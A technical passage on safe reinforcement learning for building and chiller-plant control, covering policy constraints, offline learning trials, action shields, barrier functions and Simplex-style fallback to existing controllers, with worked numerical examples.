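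One way to do this is to penalise departures from the old policy $\pi_0$. In each state, the learner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each old probability by $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

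Suppose the old policy starts a second chiller 10% of the time in some state, and $Q$ is 1 unit higher for starting it than for not starting it. The new policy starts it 23% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 86% of the time with $\beta=0.25$. But if the old policy never started the chiller in that state, the probability stays at zero however high $Q$ is for starting it.

Most existing controllers are fixed rules that give one command in each state, so a strict KL penalty would allow no change. Designers can avoid this by treating the rule's command as the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the new policy is a normal distribution of the same width, centred $\Delta$ away, the penalty is $\beta\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=0.5$ °C for a water setpoint, a change of 0.5 °C gives a penalty of $0.5\beta$ and a change of 2 °C gives a penalty of $8\beta$. Unlike the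 limit $b$ in residual RL, this penalty doesn't rule out any command, so a large enough error in $Q$ can still outweigh it.

### Keeping the old action where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) uses a count of how often each command appears in each state, instead of a penalty. If the count is below a threshold, the command keeps its old probability. The remaining probability goes to whichever command at or above the threshold has the highest estimated value.

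For example, suppose the logs contain 80 visits to a state, and the existing controller chose command A on 56 of them, B on 16 and C on 8. C looks best and A worst. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses a threshold of 10 samples in its experiments. C has fewer than 10, so the new policy chooses it 10% of the time, as the existing controller did, and chooses B the other 90%. If C had looked worst, the original method would still choose it 10% of the time, while a variant would drop it and always choose B.

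The 2017 paper proves that, with probability $1-\delta$, the new policy from the original method performs at most a small amount $\zeta$ worse than the old one. A higher threshold gives more protection but leaves less room for improvement.

The method is hard to apply directly to a plant. A plant with 50 measurements almost never returns to exactly the same state, so engineers would have to group similar states before counting. If a fixed rule always gives the same command in a state, every other command has a count of zero, and the method returns the old rule unchanged.

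### Offline learning in a real building

In *Safe HVAC Control via Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Liu, Balaji and colleagues tested offline RL in a multi-storey building with labs and offices. They had records from July 2017 to June 2018 for 15 rooms on three floors. The learned controller set each room's temperature and airflow setpoints every nine minutes.

A network trained on the logs proposed commands similar to those the rules had given in comparable conditions. A second network could shift each proposal by up to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the method used $Q$ to select among the results. The policy stayed close to the old rules mainly because of the first network. The method also had a KL term, but this discouraged large changes from one version of the learned policy to the next.

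Between 28 September and 19 October 2021, each of four offline methods ran for about a week in three rooms, one on each floor. The researchers' own method used 16.7% less energy than the default rules, and they report it was better from the first day. They compared its energy use with that of earlier weeks with similar outdoor temperatures, but had no occupancy measurements.

Some of the saving may have come from keeping the rooms less comfortable. On an index where 0 is neutral and values between −0.5 and 0.5 count as comfortable, the rooms were on average 0.31 from neutral, compared with 0.16 under the rules.

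Two of the other methods did worse than the rules and all the remaining controllers. One used 10% more energy than the rules and the other 81% more, and both averaged over 0.6 on the comfort index. Yet these two had ranked first and second in a simulator that the researchers had fitted to data.

Liu and colleagues also tested how far the method could depart from its data. When they let the second network shift commands by 0.2, the controller did badly for about 700 steps, or more than four days. In rooms without records of their own, its performance rose and fell with the outdoor temperature.

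### Copying rules, then learning in a Swiss office

Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino and ETH Zurich combined copying the existing controller with live learning in a 23 m² office near Zurich. Warm water heats the office through pipes in the ceiling, and the controller sets the opening of one valve every five minutes. The existing rule opened the valve fully when the room fell below 21 °C and closed it above 23 °C, with some preheating before working hours (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2025, *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*).

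The rule ran for 15 days in November 2023 while the researchers collected data. A neural network then learned to copy it and accounted for about 97% of the variance in the commands set aside for testing. From 23 February to 7 March 2024, the network controlled the office and continued to learn.

For comparison, the researchers ran the rule in a digital twin, a simulation of the office calibrated with measurements. The learned controller used 41% less energy than the rule, and its temperature violations totalled 43% less. Against a stricter rule that closed the valve at 22 °C, the reductions were 38% and 13%. The twin was accurate enough for energy differences this large. Given the learned controller's actual commands, it predicted 37.4 kWh, and the real office used 37.9 kWh.

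It is less clear that learning produced the saving. Silvestri and colleagues credit the live learning, but the policy was set to update only once every 576 steps, or two days, which allows about seven updates in the trial. They don't report how the original copy would have performed without them.

The learned controller also kept the room closer to 21 °C than the rules did, and a lower setpoint can save a lot of energy by itself. In *A scalable approach for real-world implementation of deep reinforcement learning controllers*, Coraci, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) simulated ordinary PI controllers in the same office over nine days in March 2024. The one set to 21 °C used 40% less energy than the one set to 22 °C.

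In April 2024, Coraci and colleagues also moved a controller to a second office after it had trained in the first office's digital twin and run in the first office itself. They filled its memory with 14 days of records from the second office's rule. In the second office's twin, the transferred controller used 2.81 kWh a day, compared with 3.55 for the rule. A learner with the same records but no previous training used 3.94 kWh a day and kept the temperature less well than the rule, so two weeks of records alone were not enough to give it a good start.

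### Why the logs may not be enough

A network can copy a controller just by predicting its commands. Improving on the controller also requires information about what other commands would have done, which the logs may not contain.

Suppose a plant sets the speed of its cooling tower fans, in percent, with the rule $a=20+0.01\cdot\text{load}$, where the load is in kilowatts. The fans then run at 30% when the load is 1,000 kW and at 50% when it is 3,000 kW. Here are three possible formulas for the plant's power use in kilowatts:

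$$P=50+0.20\cdot\text{load}-a$$
$$P=30+0.19\cdot\text{load}$$
$$P=10+0.18\cdot\text{load}+a$$

All three formulas give 220 kW at the lower load and 600 kW at the higher one, and they agree at every other point in the logs. But in the first formula running the fans faster saves power, in the second it makes no difference, and in the third it wastes power. No regression on these logs can determine which formula is right, because the fan speed changes only when the load does. Ten more years of data from the same rule wouldn't help, nor would a larger neural network. Testing the formulas on held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem either, because those data follow the same rule.

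Real logs usually contain some variation. In the Swiss office, the valve could be open or closed at 22 °C, depending on whether the room had last been too cold or too warm. Operators also override the rules, but usually for a reason. If they speed up the fans whenever a chiller is performing poorly, fast fans will look wasteful in the logs.

Chen and colleagues fitted a model to logs from an ordinary controller in a simulated office building. The model predicted the temperature to within about 0.15 °C, but when they used it for control, it consistently supplied too little heat. The logs were a poor guide to the effect of heating. The Gnu-RL policy learned from the same logs but also copied the old controller's commands, so it behaved much like that controller and supplied a reasonable level of heat. While preparing their chiller plant trials, Luo and colleagues also found models whose predictions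 did not depend on the control actions.

### Supplying what is missing

The most direct remedy is to vary the commands slightly on purpose. Suppose the engineers in the fan example raise or lower the speed by 2 points at random each hour, and the first formula is correct. Average power will be 4 kW lower in the fast hours than in the slow ones. If other causes make hourly power vary with a standard deviation of 20 kW, the standard error of this difference after 400 hours, or 17 days, is 2 kW, which is just small enough to detect the effect. With changes of 1 point, detecting the effect would take four times as long.

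Each change in such tests must last long enough for the plant to respond, and Chen and colleagues warn that the tests can disturb normal operation. Random exploration during live fine-tuning also supplies variation, which is one reason to continue learning after copying the existing controller.

Physical knowledge can replace some of the missing data. If the fan and chiller curves show that faster fans save power at this load, the engineers can reject the second and third formulas. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* replaces Gnu-RL's general matrices with physical quantities such as thermal resistance and heat capacity, which an engineer can check. Climate Change AI's *Learning to Control Buildings Like an Engineer* (2021) describes a physically constrained neural model that can learn from small datasets.

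A learner can also train entirely in a physical model. Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024) did this for the first Swiss office in *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, using a simple thermal model calibrated on the office's data. Over two months of cooling in 2023, the controller improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule without using more energy. This live test was longer than any of the trials that started from logs.

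Solinas, Macii and colleagues (2024), in *An online reinforcement learning approach for HVAC control*, compared the two approaches in simulation. Training in a detailed building model gave the best result, with 65% less energy use and better comfort. Copying from historical data and then learning live gave similar energy savings after a few months, with comfort about the same as before. The comparison is biased towards the detailed model, because the "real" building was a simulation in the same software. Copying also does not require building such a model.

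Whatever the model's source, engineers can test its response before using it for control. They hold the weather, load and starting temperatures fixed, change one command, and check the prediction. Opening the cooling valve further should make the predicted air temperature fall. In the fan example, raising the speed by 10 points would change the predicted power by −10, 0 or +10 kW, depending on the formula. The test exposes a model that ignores the command or responds in the wrong direction. It can't show whether the true effect is 5 kW or 10, so it doesn't replace deliberately varying the command on the real equipment.

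### Inherited faults and the first day

One objection to copying an existing controller is that the learned controller inherits its faults. In the Swiss office, the learned controller could set the valve to any position but still tended to switch it fully on or off, as the old rule had done. Chen and colleagues had to select by hand the days on which the old controller had worked well, which is possible only if someone can recognise them. Selecting days would not remove a fault that lasts all year, such as a poor setpoint, because it would be in every day of the logs.

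The usual argument for copying the existing controller is that the copy behaves acceptably from the first day, while learning without one can be very slow. In a building that Chen and colleagues simulated, an earlier RL controller without a copied policy had needed 47.5 simulated years to match the existing controller. Gnu-RL, which started from a copied policy, tracked the temperature as well as a similar controller from the start.

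The reply is convincing for offices, where an early mistake causes some discomfort and fine-tuning can remove faults later. But a low copying error doesn't guarantee good control on the first day, as the conference room showed, so the copy needs a supervised test controlling real equipment. It is also uncertain whether fine-tuning will remove the faults. The live trials that started from logs lasted between one and about three weeks, and Silvestri and colleagues say that running for a year or in another season would need more extensive data for the copying stage.

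During their trial, the controller once left the heating off in working hours although the room was below 21 °C. They think it relied too much on the occupancy signal, as if the people in the room would provide enough heat. The old rule would have opened the valve. Where such an error could damage equipment, a learned correction with a firm limit is better than a copy, because the original rule keeps running.

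## Checking each action before it reaches the equipment

A firm limit on a learned correction does not require checking each command. When the learned controller chooses the commands itself, a shield has to check each one before it reaches the equipment. Shields range from a cap on a setpoint to a program that plans many steps ahead. A shield built with more knowledge of the plant can give stronger guarantees, but only if that knowledge is correct.

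### Limits that need no model

The simplest shield clips each command $u$ to a fixed range:

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\max\left(u_{\min},\,\min(u_{\max},\,u)\right)$$

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on shields, uses the term "clamping" for clipping a command to its allowed range. A rate limit clips the change since the last command in the same way. If the chilled water setpoint is 7 °C, the rate limit is 0.5 °C per step and the learned controller proposes 9 °C, the plant receives 7.5 °C.

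Clamping needs no model of the plant, but it guarantees only that the command stays within limits, not that the plant does. In the house trial reported in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, a fixed rule blocked setpoints below 17 °C from both the RL and the MPC controller. This keeps the house at or above 17 °C only if the heating works and is powerful enough. Su and colleagues find the same difference on power grids, where restricting a generator's command is straightforward but keeping the resulting voltages and line flows within limits is hard because the grid responds nonlinearly.

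*A Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning Framework for HVAC Optimization* (Hedayat, Ziarati and Manganelli, 2025) describes a controller whose policy network passes its outputs through smooth functions that keep them within range and rate limits. Humidity is handled only by a penalty during training, so the network can still break the humidity limits. In a simulated building with synthetic data, the controller used 34.7% less energy than a rule-based one, while the same learning method without the physical constraints used 18.6% less than the rule-based one.

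The list of forbidden actions also depends on the plant's current condition. For example, a rule might prevent a chiller from restarting within two hours of stopping. To apply it, the shield needs a clock and a record of which machines are running.

Engineers can write such lists by hand or compute them from a model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends TEMPEST, a tool that computes shields with a probabilistic model checker. The checker calculates how likely a modelled system is to reach a forbidden state. The guarantee holds for the model, which usually has to leave out details that don't affect safety. According to the paper, deciding what to leave out takes considerable expertise.

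### The nearest permitted action

If a shield blocks a command, it has to send something else. Projection sends the permitted action closest to the proposal:

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{v}\ \|v-u\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x,v)\le 0$$

Here $x$ is the state of the plant, and $s(x,v)\le 0$ stands for all the limits that action $v$ must satisfy.

Suppose a building needs 600 tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW) and the learned controller proposes 300 tons from one chiller and 200 from another, which is 100 tons short. The projection chooses loads $a$ and $b$ that minimise $(a-300)^2+(b-200)^2$ subject to $a+b\ge 600$. Squaring penalises one large change more than two smaller ones with the same total, so the projection splits the shortage equally, giving 350 and 250 tons. If the first chiller can supply at most 320 tons, it runs at 320 and the second supplies 280.

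The allowed action nearest to the proposed one isn't always the most efficient. If the first chiller uses less power per ton, loads of 400 and 200 tons may be better than 350 and 250, even though they are further from the proposal. Which action is nearest also depends on the units. When an action includes both a water temperature in degrees and a pump flow in gallons per minute, engineers have to decide how many gallons per minute count as much as one degree.

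*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the permitted set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted actions is also permitted. Each proposed action then has only one nearest permitted action. On-off equipment doesn't satisfy this assumption. If a chiller must either be off or run at 100 tons or more, a proposal of 50 tons is equally far from 0 and 100 tons.

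The limits in a projection often come from a model or an estimate, which can be wrong. If the estimate is 600 tons but the building needs 650, the corrected action is still 50 tons short. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a power-system projection layer that left voltage violations of up to 0.0104 per unit. They say such a layer can't guarantee the limits without a fallback.

*Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) recommends a similar layer for data centre cooling, using thermodynamic models to correct a learner's exploratory commands. It claims only that this would reduce violations, not eliminate them.

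### Leaving time to stop

A plant can be within its limits even when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall. They distinguish states that satisfy the limits now from safe states, from which the controller can keep satisfying them. For example, a server room with a limit of 27 °C may be at 26 °C and warming by 0.5 °C a minute. If extra cooling takes five minutes to have any effect, the room will reach 28.5 °C whatever the controller does.

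A control barrier function, $h(x)$, measures how much margin is left. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For a plant whose state changes at the rate $f(x)+B(x)u$, the shield chooses the command closest to the proposal that satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\left(f(x)+B(x)u\right)\ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it nears zero. For the guarantee to hold, *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) requires that in every state, some command within the equipment's range satisfy the inequality. A plant that starts in the safe set then stays there if $f$ and $B$ are correct.

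Suppose servers produce 500 kW of heat, cooling acts immediately, and each 1,000 kW of uncooled heat would warm the room by 1 °C a minute. With $h=27-T$ and $\alpha=0.1$ per minute, the cooling $u$ must satisfy

$$\frac{500-u}{1000}\le 0.1\,(27-T)$$

The room needs at least 300 kW of cooling at 25 °C, 400 kW at 26 °C and 500 kW at 27 °C. If the learned controller proposes 350 kW, the shield leaves that value unchanged at 25 °C and raises it to 400 kW at 26 °C.

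If the cooling system can supply only 450 kW, no command satisfies the inequality once the temperature exceeds 26.5 °C. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for finding such conflicts between safety limits and actuator limits in advance, for plants with linear models.

The constant $\alpha$ determines how early the shield acts. In the step-by-step version in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a setting between 0 and 1 is the largest share of the margin that one step may use up. With a 2 °C margin and a setting of 0.25, at least 1.5 °C must remain after the next step. A suitable function $h$ is generally hard to derive, according to the same paper.

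Staying in the safe set doesn't ensure that the plant works properly. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how these shields can make a system settle at the wrong operating point or cycle endlessly, even when the original controller would have brought it to its target.

Su and colleagues list barrier functions among the methods that encourage a controller to respect limits but don't guarantee that it will. They mean methods that change the learning process, whereas the shield described here corrects every command.

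Another option is to check the whole policy once, after training. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) does this by calculating how far a home's temperatures can drift in one step. The calculation uses upper bounds on how sharply the policy and the building respond to changes. The researchers estimated the building's bound from recorded data, so the result could be wrong if the building can respond more sharply than those records show.

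### Requiring a safe continuation

A predictive safety filter looks several steps ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have it solve

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_{\text{learned}}-u_0\|$$

subject to

$$x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\qquad x_i\in\mathbb{X},\qquad u_i\in\mathbb{U},\qquad x_N\in\mathcal{S}$$

The sets $\mathbb{X}$ and $\mathbb{U}$ contain the permitted states and commands. The plan must end in $\mathcal{S}$, a set of states from which a known controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. In a building or process plant, that controller could be the existing one, if engineers have established from which states it can do this. The calculation resembles MPC, but it finds the safe plan whose first command is closest to the proposal rather than the one that saves the most energy.

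Suppose the learned controller proposes stopping a chiller that takes ten minutes to restart. The filter allows the stop only if some later sequence of commands would keep the building within its limits and bring it into $\mathcal{S}$.

Each accepted plan also serves as a backup. If the filter finds no new full-length plan at the next step, it plans over the remaining steps of the old one, and when no steps remain, the known controller takes over. If the model is exact and the plant starts in a safe state, the plant never breaks its limits. When the model is uncertain, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits along the plan so that the guarantee holds with a chosen probability. They demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum.

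*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) cites two earlier studies that used MPC-based filters for building energy control. Its own filter needs no model and adjusts commands according to the measured room temperature and the electricity price. But without a model, a filter can't check whether a command will make a room too cold, so it can only respond after the room is cold.

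*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing each data-centre control action in a digital twin before it reaches the equipment. Several learned policies generate candidate actions, and the program projects any unsafe ones onto the safe set and selects the best. An expert can then approve the action, change it or choose a more conservative one.

Their best controller used 4.09% less energy than a rule-based one and always kept server inlet air between 18 and 27 °C. The researchers measured this saving in the digital twin where they had also trained the controllers, although the abstract describes a case study on a real cooling system. The twin matched the real plant's total power to within 1.86% on average, which is good accuracy but doesn't show whether the twin responds correctly to commands the real plant has never received.

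### The BCOOLER trials

Luo and colleagues tested a shield on live equipment in their two chiller plants. Their controller, BCOOLER, is based on an algorithm for cooling Google's data centres and has no policy network. Every five minutes, it generates up to 100,000 combinations of its 12 setpoints and on-off commands, discards those that fail its checks and chooses from the rest.

The checks cover 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations, meaning future sensor readings. The program can enforce action constraints with certainty, such as a range of 40 to 52 °F (4.4 to 11.1 °C) for a chiller's temperature setpoint. Checking an observation constraint, which might require the supply water to stay below 45 °F (7.2 °C), requires a prediction.

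Ten neural networks predict the highest or lowest value that each constrained reading will reach in the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit, an action passes if

$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le\text{limit}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\alpha$ sets the margin. For example, if the predicted peak is 7.6 °C, the deviation is 0.3 °C and the limit is 8.0 °C, the action fails with $\alpha=2$ because $7.6+0.6=8.2$. With $\alpha=1$, the value used in the trials, the result is 7.9 and the action passes.

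Luo and colleagues say that this test keeps the readings within their limits if the predictions are right. But $\sigma$ measures only how much the networks disagree, and all ten had the same design and data, so they could share an error and still agree closely. The large number of candidates adds to the risk, because the actions that pass will include some whose peaks the networks underestimated.

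Among the actions that passed, BCOOLER usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a similar margin for uncertainty. In 5% of steps, it explored by favouring actions that might save energy but had uncertain results. The researchers retrained the networks every day on the new data.

#### Models that ignored the actions

The early models that ignored the proposed action predicted the same peak for every candidate action, so the shield could only have passed them all or rejected them all. Ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal this fault.

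The team therefore wrote a few dozen tests based on known relationships. For instance, two chillers should use more power than one when the load is 200 tons, and less when it is 800 tons. To pass more of the tests, they reduced the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and used different sets of inputs for different predictions. They accepted larger average prediction errors so that the predictions would respond better to the actions.

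Even then, the networks didn't learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The researchers solved this by training only on data collected while BCOOLER was in control, although Trane's rules had supplied about ten times as much.

The 15-minute forecast was also too short for some decisions. Chillers were not allowed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before stopping one, the controller had to predict whether the others could supply enough cooling for that long. The team wrote rules to choose how many chillers to run and left the remaining decisions to the learned part.

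#### Constraints that nobody had written down before

Facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to specify every limit exactly. Some of their constraints conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. In other cases, Trane's rule-based controller took actions that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed them. The engineers worked with Trane to relax these constraints and the limits that neither controller could meet.

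A shield also depends on accurate sensors. In some cases, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F to get a reading of 45 °F in the pipe, the limit. This saved energy, but the water would have been too warm if the pipe's sensor had been the faulty one.

#### What the trials measured

For three months, each plant alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rules. The researchers discarded data from the two hours after each change of controller and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. This comparison gave the savings of about 9% and 13%. BCOOLER met the observation constraints about as often as the rules did.

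Trane's rules were harder to beat because engineers had tuned them beforehand. But the trials ran between the cooler and warmer seasons, and BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment has little spare capacity. The researchers had no time to test the parts of the system separately, so the effect of the shield alone is unknown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the trials as two live experiments, not as evidence of a lasting rollout.

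### Training with the shield in place

Engineers can train a controller first and add the shield later, or use the shield throughout training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the shield is added later, a policy that doesn't account for it may repeatedly propose unsafe actions, and the overrides can make the system oscillate. Using the shield from the start also protects the equipment during exploration.

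However, the shield can turn different proposals into the same action. In the chiller example, projection changes a proposal of 300 and 200 tons to 350 and 250, and it changes a proposal of 250 and 150 tons to the same loads. Both proposals earn the same reward, so the learner gets no information about which was closer to being acceptable. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty of $w\|u-u_{\text{safe}}\|^2$ from the reward. The penalty is then $5{,}000w$ for the first proposal and $20{,}000w$ for the second, so the learner has a reason to move towards the permitted actions. The weight $w$ needs to be chosen carefully, because large values made some controllers much worse on a simulated pendulum.

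The learner can treat the shield as part of the plant and see only the results of the corrected actions. Or engineers can make the shield the last layer of the policy network, so that the training algorithm calculates how changing a proposed action would change the corrected one. Markgraf and colleagues compared these arrangements on four simulated tasks, including one where the controller had to balance a building's indoor temperature against electricity cost.

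With a learning method that always picks the same action in a given state, treating the shield as part of the plant worked clearly better than putting it in the network on three of the tasks, including the building. Once both approaches were corrected for aliasing, the best version with the shield in the network did at least as well on every task. With a method that samples actions from a learned distribution, the two approaches performed the same.

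For an existing plant, treating the shield as part of the plant is simpler, because it leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and works even if the shield is a list of if-then rules. But a controller trained this way may keep proposing unsafe actions and relying on the shield to correct them, so engineers can't safely remove the shield after training.

### When no action passes

A shield may reject every action because its limits contradict each other. For example, two running chillers might each need at least 1,100 gallons of water a minute while another constraint caps the total at 2,000.

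A shield may also reject every command because the plant is already outside its limits. If a server room with a limit of 27 °C has reached 28 °C, any predicted peak is at least 28 °C, so even full cooling fails the test. A shield that only blocks commands would leave the previous command in force, and that command may have caused the problem.

BCOOLER returned control to Trane's rules when it had no action left or broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance. The researchers and Trane could also switch it off by hand if its recommendations worried them, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. Returning control works only if the old rules can handle the situation.

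Predictive filters can lose their safe plan after an unexpected disturbance. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) offers another solution to this problem. Its program first finds the plan that breaks the limits least, then chooses the command closest to the learned controller's proposal that doesn't allow a larger violation. In the server room, that command would normally be strong cooling.

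A basic version of this method might never bring the plant back within its limits. The improved version makes the limits stricter towards the end of the plan and adds a barrier function for the final state. Wabersich and Zeilinger proved that, under their model's assumptions, the plant then returns to states where the original filter works, and they showed this in simulation. Engineers still have to decide which limits the program may relax. They might let a room be too warm for an hour but allow no exceptions to a pressure limit on a vessel.

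### The cost of caution

A safety margin can cancel the saving that justified the learned controller. In the BCOOLER example, $\alpha=2$ keeps the predicted water temperature 0.6 °C below its limit. If each degree changes the chiller's efficiency by about 3%, this margin increases the chiller's energy use by nearly 2%, although colder water saves some pump power. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated plants without storage, the best controller could save at most 1.3% over a good rule, so such a margin could make the learned controller perform worse than the rule.

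Oh and colleagues proved that a shield doesn't have to reduce long-run performance. If a learning method converges to the best policy, training and running it with a perfect shield gives the same result as the best policy that never breaks the limits. A perfect shield intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The proof also assumes that the plant's behaviour doesn't change over time, but chillers foul and sensors drift.

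Standard numerical methods can compute such a shield only for systems with up to about six continuous state variables, and BCOOLER used 50 measurements. Oh and colleagues therefore tested two approximate shields on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and obstacles. Learning with either shield performed at least as well as learning without one, but the shield that relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe let some violations through.

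The other simulated each proposed action followed by a backup manoeuvre, and it allowed no violations. It could guarantee this because a stopped car is safe. Many offices can also go without chillers for a while, but a chemical reactor that produces its own heat may become dangerous if the cooling stops.

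## Switching back to the existing controller

A shield corrects individual commands. When no correction is good enough, or the learned controller crashes, another controller has to take over, and the obvious choice is the one that ran the plant before. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, manages this handover.

### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

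Simplex began as a way to upgrade industrial software safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gives the example of a research department that found better setpoints for a factory process and proved them in a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install them because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to change it had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars. With Simplex, engineers can try a new controller on the real plant because a trusted one stays ready to take over.

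The design has an untrusted controller (here, the learned one), a trusted controller that serves as the fallback, a monitor and a switch. In each control period:

1. Both controllers read the sensors and compute a command.
2. The monitor works out where the untrusted command would take the plant, and whether the trusted controller could still keep the plant within its limits from there.
3. If it could, the switch sends the untrusted command to the equipment. Otherwise it sends the trusted one.

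In the 1995 design, the new software communicates with the rest of the system only through the trusted part, which can therefore shut it out. At demonstrations, the researchers invited the audience to put bugs into a program that was balancing a pendulum, and they report that the bugs couldn't make the control worse.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains that the system rejects a command that might lead to instability and otherwise accepts it, so the monitor doesn't need to assess how good the command is. Simplex therefore protects the plant's limits, but a learned controller could waste energy all day without triggering the switch.

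Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex main flight controller and a simpler one based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle. An existing building controller could play the simpler controller's role, although it has usually had much less formal testing.

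The fallback can also do much less than the controller it replaces, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. Hobbs and colleagues describe a fallback on F-16 fighters that only rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn and was diving towards the ground.

### The recoverable region

The monitor needs to know from which states the fallback can still succeed. These states form the recoverable region. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set $\mathcal{R}$ for which

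$$s\in\mathcal{R}\;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s))\in\mathcal{R},\qquad \mathcal{R}\cap\mathcal{U}=\emptyset$$

Here $\beta(s)$ is the fallback's command in state $s$, $f$ gives the next state, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains the states that break a limit. Once the fallback is in control inside $\mathcal{R}$, the plant stays there.

Their example is a rover whose fallback is to brake. A rover moving at speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. If it can brake at 1 m/s², it needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s and 8 m from 4 m/s. A rover 5 m from a wall is therefore recoverable at 2 m/s but not at 4 m/s.

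A common way to find part of a plant's recoverable region is to use a Lyapunov function, $V(x)$. Its value, similar to stored energy, is zero at the target and falls as the fallback brings the plant back. For a linear plant, it usually has the form $V=x^\top P x$, where $P$ is a matrix. All states with $V \le c$, for some value $c$, form a level set. The plant can't leave this set under the fallback because $V$ can't rise. If the whole set is within the limits, it is a safe estimate of the recoverable region.

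Suppose a room has a target of 22 °C and a limit of 27 °C. Let $x$ be its temperature above the target and $y$ the rate at which it is warming, in degrees per minute. Suppose also that under the fallback

$$\dot{x}=y,\qquad \dot{y}=-0.01x-0.2y$$

A suitable function is $V=x^2+100y^2$, because its rate of change is $-40y^2$, which is never positive. The largest level set within the limit is $V\le 25$. At 26 °C, the room is inside this set if it is warming by 0.2 °C a minute ($V=16+4=20$) but outside it if it is warming by 0.4 °C a minute ($V=16+16=32$), so a monitor that checked only the temperature would treat the two cases alike.

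This estimate is very cautious. A room at 22 °C that is warming by 0.5 °C a minute has $V=25$, at the edge of the set, yet under the fallback it would peak at about 23.8 °C. An estimate that is too large is unsafe, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that one that is too small makes the monitor switch too early, which loses some of the learned controller's benefit.

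They reduce the loss by calculating larger regions in advance and by using several fallbacks, each with its own region. On their robot, choosing among the fallbacks took 0.028 milliseconds on average. A building might use its old rules when it switches early and a costly standby cooler when it switches late.

The state also has to include anything that limits what the fallback controller can do. If a chiller can't restart within two hours of stopping, the fallback may be able to recover a server hall at 22 °C when the chiller is available but not when it has just stopped. Similarly, a recoverable region calculated for working equipment includes states that the fallback can't recover from after a pump fails.

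### How early to switch

Consider a server hall with a limit of 27 °C that warms by 0.5 °C a minute without cooling. The fallback needs 6 minutes to restore cooling, and the sensor reading is 1 minute old when it reaches the monitor. The hall can therefore warm for 7 minutes after it passes the switching threshold:

$$T_{\text{switch}}=27-0.5\,(6+1)=23.5\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

If the monitor looks only every 5 minutes, the temperature may pass the threshold just after a check, which adds up to 5 minutes:

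$$T_{\text{switch}}=27-0.5\,(6+1+5)=21.0\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

A hall that normally runs at 23 °C would then always be under the fallback controller. Checking every 10 seconds instead would require a margin of less than 0.1 °C. The learned controller can still act every five minutes if the monitor runs separately and more often.

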